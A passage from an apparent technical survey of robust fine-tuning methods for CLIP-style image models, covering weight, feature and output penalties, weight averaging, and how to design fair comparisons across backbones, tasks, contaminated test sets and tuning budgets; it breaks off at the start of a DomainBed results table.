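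*Fast Trainable Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning* (Tian, Smith and colleagues, 2023) introduces FTP, which removes the second loop. FTP reuses the gradient from the next training batch to check whether a larger radius in the previous step would have lowered the loss on that batch. It was on average 35% faster than earlier projection methods. A setting κ, between 0 and 1, controls its strength by multiplying any gradient that would shrink a radius. FTP is weakest at κ = 0, where the radii never shrink.

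#### Selective regularisation: SPD

Tian, Huang and Kira argue that L2-SP has one main weakness: it applies to all layers all the time. A large λ then prevents the model from fitting the task, and a small one does too little. Their method, selective projection decay (SPD), checks each layer at every step by computing

c = −g · (θ − θ₀),

where g is the gradient for that layer. The vector −g points in the direction that lowers the loss, and θ − θ₀ is the path the layer has taken so far. If c is positive, moving further in roughly the same direction should help, and SPD leaves the layer alone. If c is negative, SPD pulls the layer back:

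θ ← θ̃ − λr(θ̃ − θ₀), with r = max(0, d_new − d_old)/d_new.

Here θ̃ is the layer after the ordinary update, and d_old and d_new are its distances from θ₀ before and after that update. Suppose the update increases the distance from 10 to 10.5. SPD then pulls the layer back to a distance of 10 if λ = 1, or 9.5 if λ = 2. This makes λ easier to interpret than in L2-SP. Tian, Huang and Kira recommend starting with λ = 1.

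FTP and SPD use nearly the same quantity, since the gradient for an FTP radius also depends on the product of g and the layer's movement. FTP uses it to adjust that radius, which limits the movement, while SPD uses it to switch a penalty on or off. SPD also works with LoRA, whose added matrices represent the change from W₀. SPD therefore pulls them towards zero and does not need a separate copy of the pre-trained weights.

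### Keeping outputs or features close

Distance between weights is an imperfect measure of how much a model has changed, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, the model f(x) = v·w·x computes 6x both when v = 2 and w = 3 and when v = 1 and w = 6. Several methods therefore compare what the pre-trained and fine-tuned models compute for each training image. They usually have to run the frozen pre-trained model alongside the one in training, which takes extra time and memory.

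Li and Hoiem developed Learning without Forgetting (LwF) for learning tasks in sequence. Before training, LwF records the output scores that the original network, with its original head, gives to the new task's images. It then penalizes the network for changing those scores while it learns the new task. It requires no data from the old task. With CLIP, the zero-shot head can serve as the original head.

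LDIFS, from Mukhoti and colleagues, compares features. The penalty for an image x is

λ Σₗ ‖φₗ(x; θ) − φₗ(x; θ₀)‖²,

where φₗ(x; θ) denotes the features at internal layer l. Mukhoti and colleagues include several layers because preserving only the last one did little to stop the model from forgetting concepts outside the fine-tuning task. That was the main problem they wanted to solve, and it is not the same as accuracy on shifted images of the same classes. Later papers sometimes simplify the method. The formula that Yuan and colleagues list for LDIFS has only the final image features, and Morelli and colleagues test a similar penalty on the final features alone.

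#### Using text to choose what to preserve

CAR-FT and Lipsum-FT use CLIP's text encoder to determine which feature changes matter. The formulas here follow the summary by Yuan and colleagues.

CAR-FT tries to preserve the model's ability to recognise the context of an image, for example whether it is a photo or a sketch. The text encoder turns descriptions of contexts into vectors, and comparing an image with them gives a probability for each context. The penalty is

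λ KL(p₀(x) ‖ p_θ(x)),

where p₀ and p_θ are the context probabilities under the old and new models. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is Σ p₀ log(p₀/p_θ) and equals zero when the two agree. If the old model gives probabilities of 0.9 for "sketch" and 0.1 for "photo", and the new one gives 0.5 for each, the divergence is about 0.37.

Lipsum-FT uses random texts instead of descriptions. With M texts t₁, …, t_M and their text vectors ψ(tᵢ), its penalty is

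(λ/2M) Σᵢ [ψ(tᵢ) · φ(x; θ) − ψ(tᵢ) · φ(x; θ₀)]².

The bracket equals ψ(tᵢ) · Δφ, where Δφ is the change in the image features. Lipsum-FT therefore penalizes feature changes only along the text vectors, whereas LDIFS penalizes them in every direction. If the random texts cover the directions that class names use, Lipsum-FT's penalty should protect the match between images and text while allowing other changes.

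#### Penalising changes on altered images

Output and feature penalties have a common weakness: they compare the two models only on the images available for fine-tuning. A model could match its pre-trained version on ImageNet photographs and still differ on sketches. Yuan and colleagues try to deal with this by creating substitutes for shifted images. Their method, FRR-FT, applies random image changes to each training image x to make an altered version x̃, and minimises

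L(θ) + λ₁‖f_θ(x̃) − f₀(x̃)‖² + λ₂ KL(f_θ(x) ‖ f_θ(x̃)),

averaged over the batch. The λ₁ term keeps the new model's outputs on altered images close to those of the pre-trained model f₀. The λ₂ term makes the new model give similar predictions for an image and its altered version.

Yuan and colleagues describe this as regularisation in "function space", meaning that it compares the models as functions from images to outputs. In practice, it is an output penalty on augmented images plus a consistency penalty. Whether it covers natural shifts depends on the augmentation, and an altered photograph is still very different from a drawing. Taori and colleagues' results on synthetic shifts are a reason for caution.

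#### Preserving a dictionary of concepts

SAE-FT, from Morelli and colleagues, starts from the observation that two sets of features can have the same overall geometry but represent different concepts. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the pre-trained model's image features. This small network describes each feature vector r as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

s = TopK(W_e r), r ≈ W_d s.

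TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Many of the dictionary's directions correspond to recognisable concepts, such as "ladder" or "red paint".

With a squared penalty on the final features, the geometry stayed almost identical to the pre-trained model's, but only 67% of the active dictionary entries remained the same. After plain fine-tuning, the figure was 19%. SAE-FT therefore penalises changes in the entries directly. Let Δr be the change in an image's features and Δs the change in its dictionary entries. The penalty is

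λ_resid‖Δr − W_dΔs‖² + (λ_add/p) Σₖ |sₖ|,

where p is the size of the dictionary and the sum covers only entries that were zero in the pre-trained model. The λ_resid term discourages changes that the dictionary can't describe. The λ_add term discourages new concepts. Since exactly K entries are active, the model mostly has to adapt by giving the existing concepts different weights. To tell a fire truck from a pickup truck, for example, it can give more weight to the ladder and less to the red paint.

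Training the autoencoder adds a stage but needs no labels, and the autoencoder can be discarded after fine-tuning. The method depends on how well the dictionary captures the concepts that matter for the task.

### Keeping the pre-training loss

Plain fine-tuning of CLIP usually drops the text encoder and replaces the contrastive loss with cross-entropy. FLYP, or finetune like you pretrain, the 2023 method by Goyal and colleagues, does neither. It turns each label into a caption such as "a photo of a dog" and continues CLIP's original training on these image-caption pairs. For a batch of N pairs, with sᵢⱼ the scaled similarity of image i and caption j, the loss is

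−(1/2N) Σᵢ [log(exp(sᵢᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)) + log(exp(sᵢᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ))].

The first loss term trains the model to match each image to its caption, and the second trains it to match each caption to its image. Fine-tuning updates both encoders, and the fine-tuned text encoder provides the classification head at test time.

Class labels are unusual captions because many images share the same one. In a batch of 512 images spread evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, about 130 pairs of images have the same class, but FLYP's loss treats each image as a mismatch for the other's caption. FLYP has no penalty, so it has no λ. The learning rate and number of training steps control how far the model moves from its pretrained weights.

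FLYP changes the loss and also trains the text encoder. Mukhoti and colleagues include a variant, FLYP-CE, that trains both encoders with cross-entropy, so comparing it with FLYP isolates the effect of the loss.

#### Adding a teacher: CaRot and TRACER

CaRot adds two terms to contrastive fine-tuning. One raises the smallest singular value of the covariance matrix of the ID inputs, which measures how much they vary in the direction where they vary least. The other is self-distillation: a second copy of the model, called the teacher, provides target outputs for the model in training, called the student. The teacher's weights ψ are an exponential moving average (EMA) of the student's:

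ψ ← mψ + (1 − m)θ,

with m slightly below 1.

*TRACER* (Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that an EMA teacher becomes too similar to the student as training goes on, so its influence fades. If m = 0.999 and the teacher is updated at each of 10,000 steps, the pre-trained weights and the first 1,000 steps together make up only about 0.01% of the final average. CaRot updates its teacher less often, which slows this process but adds a schedule to tune.

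TRACER replaces the EMA with a weighted average over the whole of training:

ψ ← (1 − ω)ψ + ωθ, with ω = κ(τₜ)/Σⱼ κ(τⱼ),

where the sum runs over all steps up to the present one and τ is the fraction of training completed. The weighting function κ is high at the beginning and end of training and low in the middle. Under this weighting, the first tenth of training makes up about 20% of the final teacher. The full loss is the contrastive loss plus λ_SD times the distillation loss, which compares the features and similarity scores of teacher and student in four ways.

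To justify distillation over L2-SP, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues solve a simplified version of the problem with linear encoders. In their formulas, both penalties keep the pre-trained weights in directions where the fine-tuning data provide no information. The two methods therefore differ less than the paper suggests when it describes L2-SP as blending old and new weights in all directions. They differ only in the directions that the data cover. Distillation from a fixed teacher mixes the new and old solutions in the same proportion in all of these directions, 1/(1 + λ) to λ/(1 + λ), while L2-SP moves further toward the new solution in directions where the data vary more.

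The teacher makes training slower. On an Nvidia H100 GPU, training ViT-B/16 for one pass through ImageNet took about 16 minutes with plain fine-tuning, 22 with TRACER and 29 with CaRot.

### Averaging weights after training

WiSE-FT, the method of Wortsman and colleagues, leaves fine-tuning unchanged and then averages the weights of the zero-shot model, θ₀, and the fine-tuned model, θ₁:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

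With α = 0 this is the zero-shot model, and with α = 1 it is the fine-tuned one. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when one knows nothing about the expected shift. The result is a single model, so it takes no more compute to run than the fine-tuned model. Because one can try many values of α without retraining, it is tempting to choose α on the OOD test data, and published tables sometimes list an "optimal α" chosen this way.

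Averaging two models' weights is exactly the same as averaging their outputs if fine-tuning has changed only the head, but not if it has also changed the backbone. Morelli and colleagues compared the features of a weight-averaged model with the average of the two models' features. Similarity to the zero-shot features was 0.83 for the weight-averaged model and 0.67 for the averaged features, compared with 0.40 for plain fine-tuning on the same measure.

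Model soups average several fine-tuned models instead:

θ = (1/M) Σₘ θₘ.

A model soup averages the weights of M models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights with different hyperparameters or random seeds. A "greedy" soup starts with the model that has the best validation accuracy and adds each of the others only if this does not lower the averaged model's validation accuracy. A soup has no strength setting like α, and the average need not include the pre-trained weights. It requires M training runs, although a hyperparameter search may already have produced the models.

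### The same update under a penalty, a projection and an interpolation

A model with two weights shows how these approaches differ. Suppose both weights start at 0 and the task loss is

L = ½[9(w₁ − 4)² + (w₂ − 3)²].

Plain fine-tuning moves the weights to (4, 3), a distance of 5 from the start. The loss is nine times as steep in w₁ as in w₂.

| Treatment | Final weights | Distance from start | Task loss |
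|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | (0, 0) | 0 | 76.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | (4, 3) | 5 | 0 |
| L2-SP, λ = 1 | (3.6, 1.5) | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Projection once, after training, γ = 2.5 | (2, 1.5) | 2.5 | 19.1 |
| Projection after every step, γ = 2.5 | (2.46, 0.45) | 2.5 | 13.9 |
| Interpolation, α = 0.5 | (2, 1.5) | 2.5 | 19.1 |

L2-SP keeps 9/(9 + 1) = 90% of the change in w₁ but 1/(1 + 1) = 50% of the change in w₂. Interpolation halves both changes, regardless of how much each matters for the task. A single projection after training also halves both here, because it too moves the weights back along a straight line.

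Projection during training gives a different result. Each time the weights reach the limit, the next gradient step can still move them along it, and they settle at the point within the limit where the loss is lowest. L2-SP would reach the same point with λ ≈ 5.6. In this example, the two methods make the same trade-off between loss and distance, and differ only in whether they penalize distance or set a maximum.

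EWC's result would also depend on the Fisher values. With λ = 1 and Fisher values of 9 for w₁ and 0.1 for w₂, it would end at about (2, 2.7), because the penalty would restrict w₁, which mattered for pre-training, and leave w₂ mostly free to change.

The table can't show which result is best out of distribution. A lower task loss means a better fit to the fine-tuning data, and the change in w₁ that L2-SP preserves could harm accuracy on sketches.

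### When weight interpolation fails

In the two-weight example the loss is shaped like a bowl, so every point between the old and new weights has a reasonable loss. This is not guaranteed for neural networks. The tiny model f(x) = v·w·x, for example, computes 2x both with v = 2 and w = 1 and with v = −2 and w = −1. Both models are perfect, but their average, halfway along the straight line between them, has v = 0 and w = 0 and outputs zero for every input.

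If two groups train the same architecture from different random weights, averaging the trained weights usually gives a model that classifies no better than chance. Interpolation works only if the loss stays low along the whole straight line between the two models, a property called linear mode connectivity. Networks that share part of their training often have it. Wortsman and colleagues found it between zero-shot CLIP and its fine-tuned versions. On ImageNet and five shifted test sets, every interpolated model was at least as accurate as the corresponding weighted average of the two models' accuracies. They observed this in experiments but did not prove it, so it should be checked for each new backbone and training recipe. A high learning rate or long training could take the fine-tuned model out of the connected region.

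Interpolation can also lower accuracy when the pre-trained model performs badly on the task, even if the path between the two models is fine. Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025), in *FRAMES-VQA*, give this as one reason why WiSE-FT did worse than plain fine-tuning at answering questions about images. But Wortsman and colleagues saw gains on satellite and camera-trap images even though zero-shot CLIP was weak on both.

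Some backbones have no zero-shot head, so WiSE-FT has no complete classifier at the pre-trained end of its interpolation. Researchers have found ways around this, although Tian, Dai and colleagues conclude that WiSE-FT applies only to image-text models. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) interpolates between the linear-probing and LP-FT models, which is a sensible pair because LP-FT starts from the linear-probing model. Wortsman and colleagues built a head for a vision transformer trained without text by matching its pre-training classes to ImageNet's by hand.

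### Which combinations count as one method

The families overlap, so a comparison has to define the boundaries between methods. L2-SP interpolates slightly between the current and pretrained weights at every training step. If TPGM projects only at the end of training, it amounts to WiSE-FT with a separate, learned α for each layer. CaRot combines a contrastive loss, a feature penalty and weight averaging.

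Other combinations are optional. Mukhoti and colleagues test L2-SP with a zero-shot head and with a linearly probed one. WiSE-FT can follow almost any method that trains the full model, and *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) applies it to its own fine-tuned models. That paper also uses a WiSE-FT model as a teacher for further fine-tuning, so the averaged model becomes the reference for an output penalty.

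A comparison can easily become unfair if a new method includes weight interpolation and the methods it is compared with do not, because the interpolation may account for the whole difference. Tian, Smith and colleagues note that when FLYP and WiSE-FT are used together, WiSE-FT contributes most of the improvement. The simplest solution is to treat the starting head and interpolation as separate choices, and to report every training method with both kinds of head, with and without interpolation. For five training methods, that makes 20 combinations but only 10 sets of training runs, since interpolation needs no training.

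### What each method requires

The table assumes an image classifier with a trainable head. "Copy" means a stored copy of the pre-trained weights, and "old-model pass" means running the frozen pre-trained model on each training batch. "Once" in the text-encoder column means the encoder is needed only before training, to build a head or a set of text vectors.

| Method | Weights changed | Extra passes or memory | Text encoder | Strength setting | Combining with other methods |
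|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | Head | None; cheaper than plain fine-tuning | No | Penalty on head weights | First stage of LP-FT |
| LoRA | Small added matrices and head | Less memory than plain fine-tuning | No | Rank r | SPD and output or feature penalties |
| LP-FT | Head, then all | Short first stage | No | Learning rate and length of second stage | Most penalties; WiSE-FT |
| L2-SP | All | Copy | No | λ | LP-FT; WiSE-FT |
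| EWC | All | Copy, one Fisher value per weight, pass over pre-training data | No | λ | LP-FT; WiSE-FT |
| TPGM | All | Copy, second training loop on validation data | No | None direct; training sets the radii | LP-FT; WiSE-FT |
| FTP | All | Copy | No | κ | LP-FT; WiSE-FT |
| SPD | All, or LoRA matrices | Copy, except with LoRA | No | λ | LoRA; WiSE-FT |
| LwF | All | Old-model pass or stored outputs | Once, for CLIP | λ | WiSE-FT |
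| LDIFS | Image encoder and head | Copy, old-model pass | No | λ | LP-FT; WiSE-FT |
| CAR-FT | Image encoder and head | Copy, old-model pass | Once, for context vectors | λ | WiSE-FT |
| Lipsum-FT | Image encoder and head | Copy, old-model pass, random texts | Yes, frozen | λ | WiSE-FT |
| FRR-FT | Image encoder and head | Copy, old-model pass, second pass of new model | Once | λ₁ and λ₂ | WiSE-FT |
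| SAE-FT | Image encoder and head | Copy, old-model pass, sparse autoencoder | Once, for a zero-shot head | λ_resid and λ_add | WiSE-FT |
| FLYP | Image and text encoders | Text-encoder passes | Yes, trained | None separate; learning rate and training length | Weight penalties; WiSE-FT |
| CaRot | Image and text encoders | Teacher copy and pass, singular-value term | Yes, trained | Weights of the two added terms | Already includes a contrastive loss and a teacher |
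| TRACER | Image and text encoders | Teacher copy and pass | Yes, trained | λ_SD | Already includes a contrastive loss and a teacher |
| WiSE-FT | None in training; averages two models | Copy | Once, or another model for the second end | α | Almost any method with connected end points |
| Model soups | None in training; averages several models | Several fine-tuned models | No | Choice of models | Any method whose models share a starting point |

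## Choosing the starting models, the fine-tuning tasks and the test sets

A fair comparison runs every fine-tuning method on every backbone. Suppose a study fine-tunes ViT-B/32 with L2-SP and the larger ViT-L/14 with FLYP, and FLYP scores 15 points higher on the shifted test sets. The lead could come from the method or from the backbone. Also running L2-SP on ViT-L/14 and FLYP on ViT-B/32 would separate the effect of the method from that of the backbone, and show whether FLYP's advantage depends on the backbone. A method's lead in a published table may be due to the backbone if it shrinks or disappears among rows with the same backbone.

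### Varying one property of the backbone at a time

OpenAI trained ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 on the same data, so they make a convenient size series. Moving from ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16 raises the number of patches per 224 × 224 image from 49 to 196 but leaves the image encoder at roughly 86 million weights. Moving to ViT-L/14 raises the number of patches to 256 and the encoder's size to roughly 300 million weights.

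To study the effect of pre-training data, researchers can keep the architecture fixed and change only the data. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) lists zero-shot accuracies for two ViT-B/32 models, one trained by OpenAI and the other trained on LAION-400M, a public dataset about the same size as OpenAI's.

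| Pre-training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 63.38 | 55.96 | 69.24 | 31.44 | 42.32 | 44.14 |
| LAION-400M | 62.94 | 55.14 | 73.48 | 21.64 | 49.39 | 43.94 |

The two models have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, and their mean accuracies over ImageNet-V2, -R, -A and -Sketch are 49.7% and 49.9%. But OpenAI's model is almost 10 points better on ImageNet-A, and the LAION model is 7 points better on ImageNet-Sketch. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) reports that OpenAI's models and their open-source counterparts improve differently with scale, even though their architectures are identical. If a study takes its small model from one source and its large model from the other, size will seem to help on some test sets and hurt on others.

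The starting models should also be pre-trained on the same amount of data. When Ramanujan and colleagues cut ImageNet and iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, to the same number of images, models pre-trained on each were about equally robust after fine-tuning. If the datasets had differed in size, they could have mistaken the effect of dataset size for an effect of the images' content.

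Every method should start from the same checkpoint and, where possible, the same head. For CLIP, this can be the zero-shot head. For a backbone without a text encoder, one can train a linear probe once and use it as the starting head for every method. Plain fine-tuning from that head is LP-FT, so one set of runs covers both. To check the setup, one can test each model before its first training step. If the accuracies differ, the methods have different checkpoints, heads or image preprocessing.

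### Three controls

Each backbone and task needs results for no fine-tuning, plain fine-tuning and linear probing. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Kang and Ryu, 2026) reports all three for ViT-B/16 on six tasks. The table shows four of these tasks, with in-distribution scores in percent.

| Task | Zero-shot | Linear probing | Plain fine-tuning | Their method |
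|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3 | 79.9 | 81.4 | 83.3 |
| Flowers102 (flower species) | 71.0 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 98.9 |
| PCam (tumour tissue) | 54.0 | 82.6 | 89.1 | 89.4 |
| iWildCam (camera traps) | 8.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 | 51.3 |

On Flowers102, the new method is 8.5 points better than plain fine-tuning but only 3.0 points better than linear probing. A study that left out linear probing would make the method look much more useful on this task than it is.

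The zero-shot row is needed because whether a fine-tuning method appears to improve robustness depends on the baseline. Chopra and colleagues report that TPGM scores 7.2 points higher than plain fine-tuning on ImageNet-R but 4.8 points lower than zero-shot CLIP.

Plain fine-tuning is a useful control only if it uses the same training images as the new method. Oh and colleagues tested the parts of their method on ViT-B/32. Replacing random crops with stronger augmentation raised mean OOD accuracy from 48.9% to 50.7%. Adding their own idea, text that describes each augmentation, raised it to 51.4%. If the control had used only random crops, the text would have seemed to add 2.5 points instead of 0.7.

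### Fine-tuning tasks beyond ImageNet

CLIP is already good at ImageNet, so a method that barely changes the model can do well there. Camera-trap and satellite images are a harder test. Zero-shot ViT-B/32 scores only 7.45% on iWildCam, the camera-trap task in WILDS, and 12.96% on FMoW, its satellite task. Mayilvahanan and colleagues avoided both datasets for that reason, but low starting accuracy is useful for comparing fine-tuning methods because it exposes those that restrict changes to the model too much.

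Morelli and colleagues found such a difference when they compared their own method, SAE-FT, with a simple squared penalty on feature changes. The penalty did as well as SAE-FT on FMoW but worse on iWildCam. The best values of α for WiSE-FT were 0.8 on iWildCam and 0.9 on FMoW, which give the fine-tuned model much more weight than the usual 0.5. If a study uses only ImageNet, no one will notice this error until someone tries the winning method on a task that CLIP has not learned.

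The three most useful additional tasks differ in what changes between training and testing:

- iWildCam has 182 animal species. According to *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (2021), the training set has about 130,000 photographs from 243 cameras, and the OOD validation and test sets come from 32 and 48 other cameras. The main score is macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and gives rare species as much weight as common ones.
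- FMoW has 62 types of building and land use. Models train on images from before 2013 and are tested on images from 2016 onwards. The usual OOD score is accuracy in the worst region of the world.
- DomainNet has no single official training style. The styles differ in size, from 48,833 clip-art images to 175,327 photographs, so one should cut the training sets to equal size. Otherwise clip art may look like a poor style to learn from when it is only a smaller one.

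A paper has to state the exact split, because descriptions vary. Yuan and colleagues describe an iWildCam training set of about 201,000 images from 323 cameras, which is the total number of cameras in all the WILDS splits (243 + 32 + 48). They also describe FMoW as withholding 17 countries, whereas *Contextual Vision Transformers for Robust Representation Learning* (2023) describes a split by year. If two papers report plain fine-tuning scores that differ by many points on the "same" task, a different split or metric is one of the first things to check for.

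A comparison also needs several tasks, because progress on one kind of shift may not carry over to another. Augmentation helps on ImageNet-R, for example, but *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) also tested it on photographs of shopfronts, with test sets that changed only the year, the camera or the country. Moving from North America to France roughly doubled the error rate, and no method helped much. *ODP-Bench* (2025) collects 29 OOD datasets for readers who want other kinds of shift.

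The size of the training set should vary too. Wenzel and colleagues used each full dataset and subsets with 100 and 10 images per class. On ImageNet, those subsets would have 100,000 and 10,000 images. Drawing the smaller subset from the larger one keeps their content as similar as possible. If a method is tested at only one size, its rank may depend on that size, which is a concern for benchmarks that use only small datasets for fine-tuning.

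### What the grid costs and where to cut it

The compute a training run needs depends on how many images it processes and the compute per image, which is roughly proportional to the number of patches times the number of weights. By this estimate, an image takes about 4 times as much compute with ViT-B/16 as with ViT-B/32, and about 18 times as much with ViT-L/14. One pass through ImageNet took about 16 minutes for ViT-B/16 in the timings by Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, so it would take about 75 minutes for ViT-L/14 on the same hardware. A pass through iWildCam takes about a tenth as much compute as a pass through ImageNet.

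A grid of four backbones (the three OpenAI models and a LAION-trained ViT-B/32) and three training sets (ImageNet, 100 images per class of ImageNet, and iWildCam) has twelve combinations. If each is trained for the same number of passes over the data, ViT-L/14 on full ImageNet alone accounts for almost two thirds of the total cost. Dropping that combination for every method saves this money and leaves the methods on equal terms, but the study can then no longer show whether they behave differently on a large model with plenty of data.

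This grid already saves some compute by testing the second pre-training set at only one size. Other reasonable cuts are to keep one method from each family, or to run the largest backbone only on the small training sets. Dropping test sets saves little, since they require no extra training. Running the largest backbone only for the new method and the controls is a poor cut, because it leaves empty cells for the competing methods, and the overall averages then cover different sets of models for different methods.

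### Whether the test sets are still out-of-distribution

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch were new to models trained on ImageNet because ImageNet's makers had told annotators to collect only photographs, but web-scale collections contain many drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-copies of 1,553 of the 50,889 ImageNet-Sketch images (3.1%) in LAION-400M, compared with 18 in ImageNet's training set. For ImageNet-R, they found near-copies of 297 images in LAION-400M and 104 in ImageNet's training set. They found none for ObjectNet in either dataset.

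To find out how much such images help, they retrained CLIP without them. For each test image, they deleted every LAION image that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet training image was. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images for ImageNet-Sketch and 5.7 million for ImageNet-R. Accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 72.9% to 69.5% on ImageNet-R. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would be expected to reach about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

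Deleting the sketches that resemble test images still leaves millions of other sketches in the training data. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) use the term domain contamination for training data that contain the style of the test set, though not its images. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort the rest. At least 6.4% of the images that remained after the 2023 experiment's deletions were renditions.

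They then built LAION-Natural, a set of 57 million natural images, and trained a ViT-B/32 on it from scratch. They compared it with models trained on equally large sets that included renditions. The table gives mean zero-shot accuracy in percent over five natural and seven rendition test sets.

| Training set (57 million images) | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.88 | 21.98 |
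| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 37.28 | 40.48 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.62 | 40.66 |

Removing renditions from the training data cuts accuracy on renditions by almost half but hardly changes accuracy on natural images. The classifiers were strict but imperfect, so a few renditions probably remained in LAION-Natural. The true effect may therefore be slightly larger. The experiment used one architecture and at most 57 million images, although the ratio was stable from 4 million images upwards.

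For CLIP, then, the ImageNet-R score in a comparison of fine-tuning methods mostly measures how much each method preserves of what the model learned from drawings during pre-training. That is worth knowing, but it differs from the ability to handle an unfamiliar style. If a method improves results on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch but not on iWildCam or FMoW, that is a sign that its gains come from preserving this knowledge. Mayilvahanan and colleagues released their models, so one can test this explanation by adding two backbones to the grid, one trained on LAION-Natural and one on the random sample. If the method's gain on renditions is much smaller with the LAION-Natural backbone, the gain probably depends on preserving knowledge of drawings.

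Ordinary decontamination doesn't solve this. The curators of CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, removed images that matched common evaluation sets, as *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes. *Training CLIP models on Data from Scientific Papers* (2023) used the same kind of filter on two collections of figures and removed 0.7% of one and 0.4% of the other. Such filters remove copies of test images but keep other images in the same style. Outsiders can't count the copies in the training data of OpenAI's CLIP because the data are private. Statistical tests for contamination are a poor substitute, at least for language models. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) found that they gave false alarms or lacked power on sets as small as benchmarks.

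### LAION-C

Another approach is to create images that the web is unlikely to contain. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that blur, noise and compression, the distortions in ImageNet-C, are common online. They designed six stranger distortions, each with five levels of intensity, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. The benchmark groups 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as "dog" and "boat", with 273 photographs each, giving 131,040 distorted images.

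There is good but indirect evidence that these images are less familiar to web-trained models. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C is about 40. The accuracies of nine LAION-trained models also varied more on LAION-C, with a standard deviation of about 27 points compared with about 10 on other OOD sets, though the range of distortion intensities may explain part of that. The images are hard but still recognisable. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large model on the same distortions, its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers.

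That experiment also shows that using augmentation that resembles a test distortion spoils the benchmark, because the fine-tuning method will gain on that distortion and little elsewhere. Because LAION-C is synthetic, it should only supplement natural test sets such as iWildCam.

### Shared images and missing classes

Some test sets overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues included the line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch in ImageNet-R, apart from mirrored copies and some faulty images. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 drawings for each of ImageNet-R's 200 classes, so up to 10,000 of ImageNet-R's 30,000 images could come from it. An average over both sets counts these drawings twice and favours methods that do well on sketches.

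The overlap is more serious if one of the sets is used for training. *LEVI* (2024) fine-tunes on ImageNet-Sketch and tests on ImageNet-R, so some test images may also be training images. If so, the gain would be large on ImageNet-R's line drawings and much smaller on its toys and embroidery. Removing near-copies before testing fixes this. ImageNet-C and LAION-C have a related problem because both consist of altered ImageNet validation images. Choosing hyperparameters on the original validation images therefore uses the same photographs as the OOD test.

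Other test sets cover only some of the ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50 is about 76% accurate on all 1,000 classes, but Hendrycks and colleagues measured 92.1% on ImageNet images from the 200 classes in ImageNet-R, and 36.1% on ImageNet-R itself. The shift therefore lowers accuracy by 56 points, but using the full ImageNet score would suggest 40. One should restrict the model's predictions to the classes in each test set and compute ID accuracy on the same classes. ImageNet-A needs a separate calculation because its 200 classes differ from ImageNet-R's.

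Selecting ImageNet-A's images with a ResNet-50 also biases comparisons between backbones. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-101, which is closely related to the ResNet-50, scores 4.47% on the set, while OpenAI's ViT-B/32 scores 31.44% despite being less accurate on ImageNet. Part of that difference may come from the selection. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for large vision-language models, also uses models to select its OOD images. Such sets are safer for comparing methods on one backbone than for comparing backbones, since a backbone that resembles the selecting model is at a disadvantage.

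## Tuning every method equally and selecting without the test data

Even when the backbones, tasks and test sets are fixed, the result of a comparison depends on how much each method is tuned. Suppose researchers compare a method with itself under two names, and its OOD accuracy across reasonable settings is normally distributed with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 1 point. If they try 3 settings under one name and 30 under the other and keep the highest OOD accuracy for each, they should expect about 60.8% and 62.0%. This 1.2-point gap is larger than the improvement some papers claim for a new method. New methods tend to get more trials because their developers try many settings while designing them.

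### DomainBed

The best-known demonstration comes from domain generalisation, where a model learns from several data sources, called domains, and must work on a new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a testbed called DomainBed to test whether the field's specialised methods still helped when everything else was equal. The baseline was empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools the training domains and minimises the average loss, much as plain fine-tuning does.

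"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compared ERM with eight specialised methods on seven datasets. CORAL, MMD, DANN and C-DANN push the features of different domains towards the same distribution. DRO gives more weight to domains with larger errors, and IRM tries to learn features for which the same linear classifier is best in every domain. Mixup trains on blends of examples from different domains, and MLDG simulates generalising to a new domain during training. All methods fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with the same data augmentation, except on two datasets of handwritten digits, which used a smaller network.

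For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one domain at a time for testing and tried 20 randomly drawn settings for each method. They repeated the whole study three times with new settings, initial weights and data splits, so that the effect of a lucky search would be visible as variation between repeats. In total, they trained 45,900 networks. The table gives mean OOD accuracy (%) over the seven datasets under three rules for choosing among the 20 settings.

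| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | Best specialised method | Worst specialised method |
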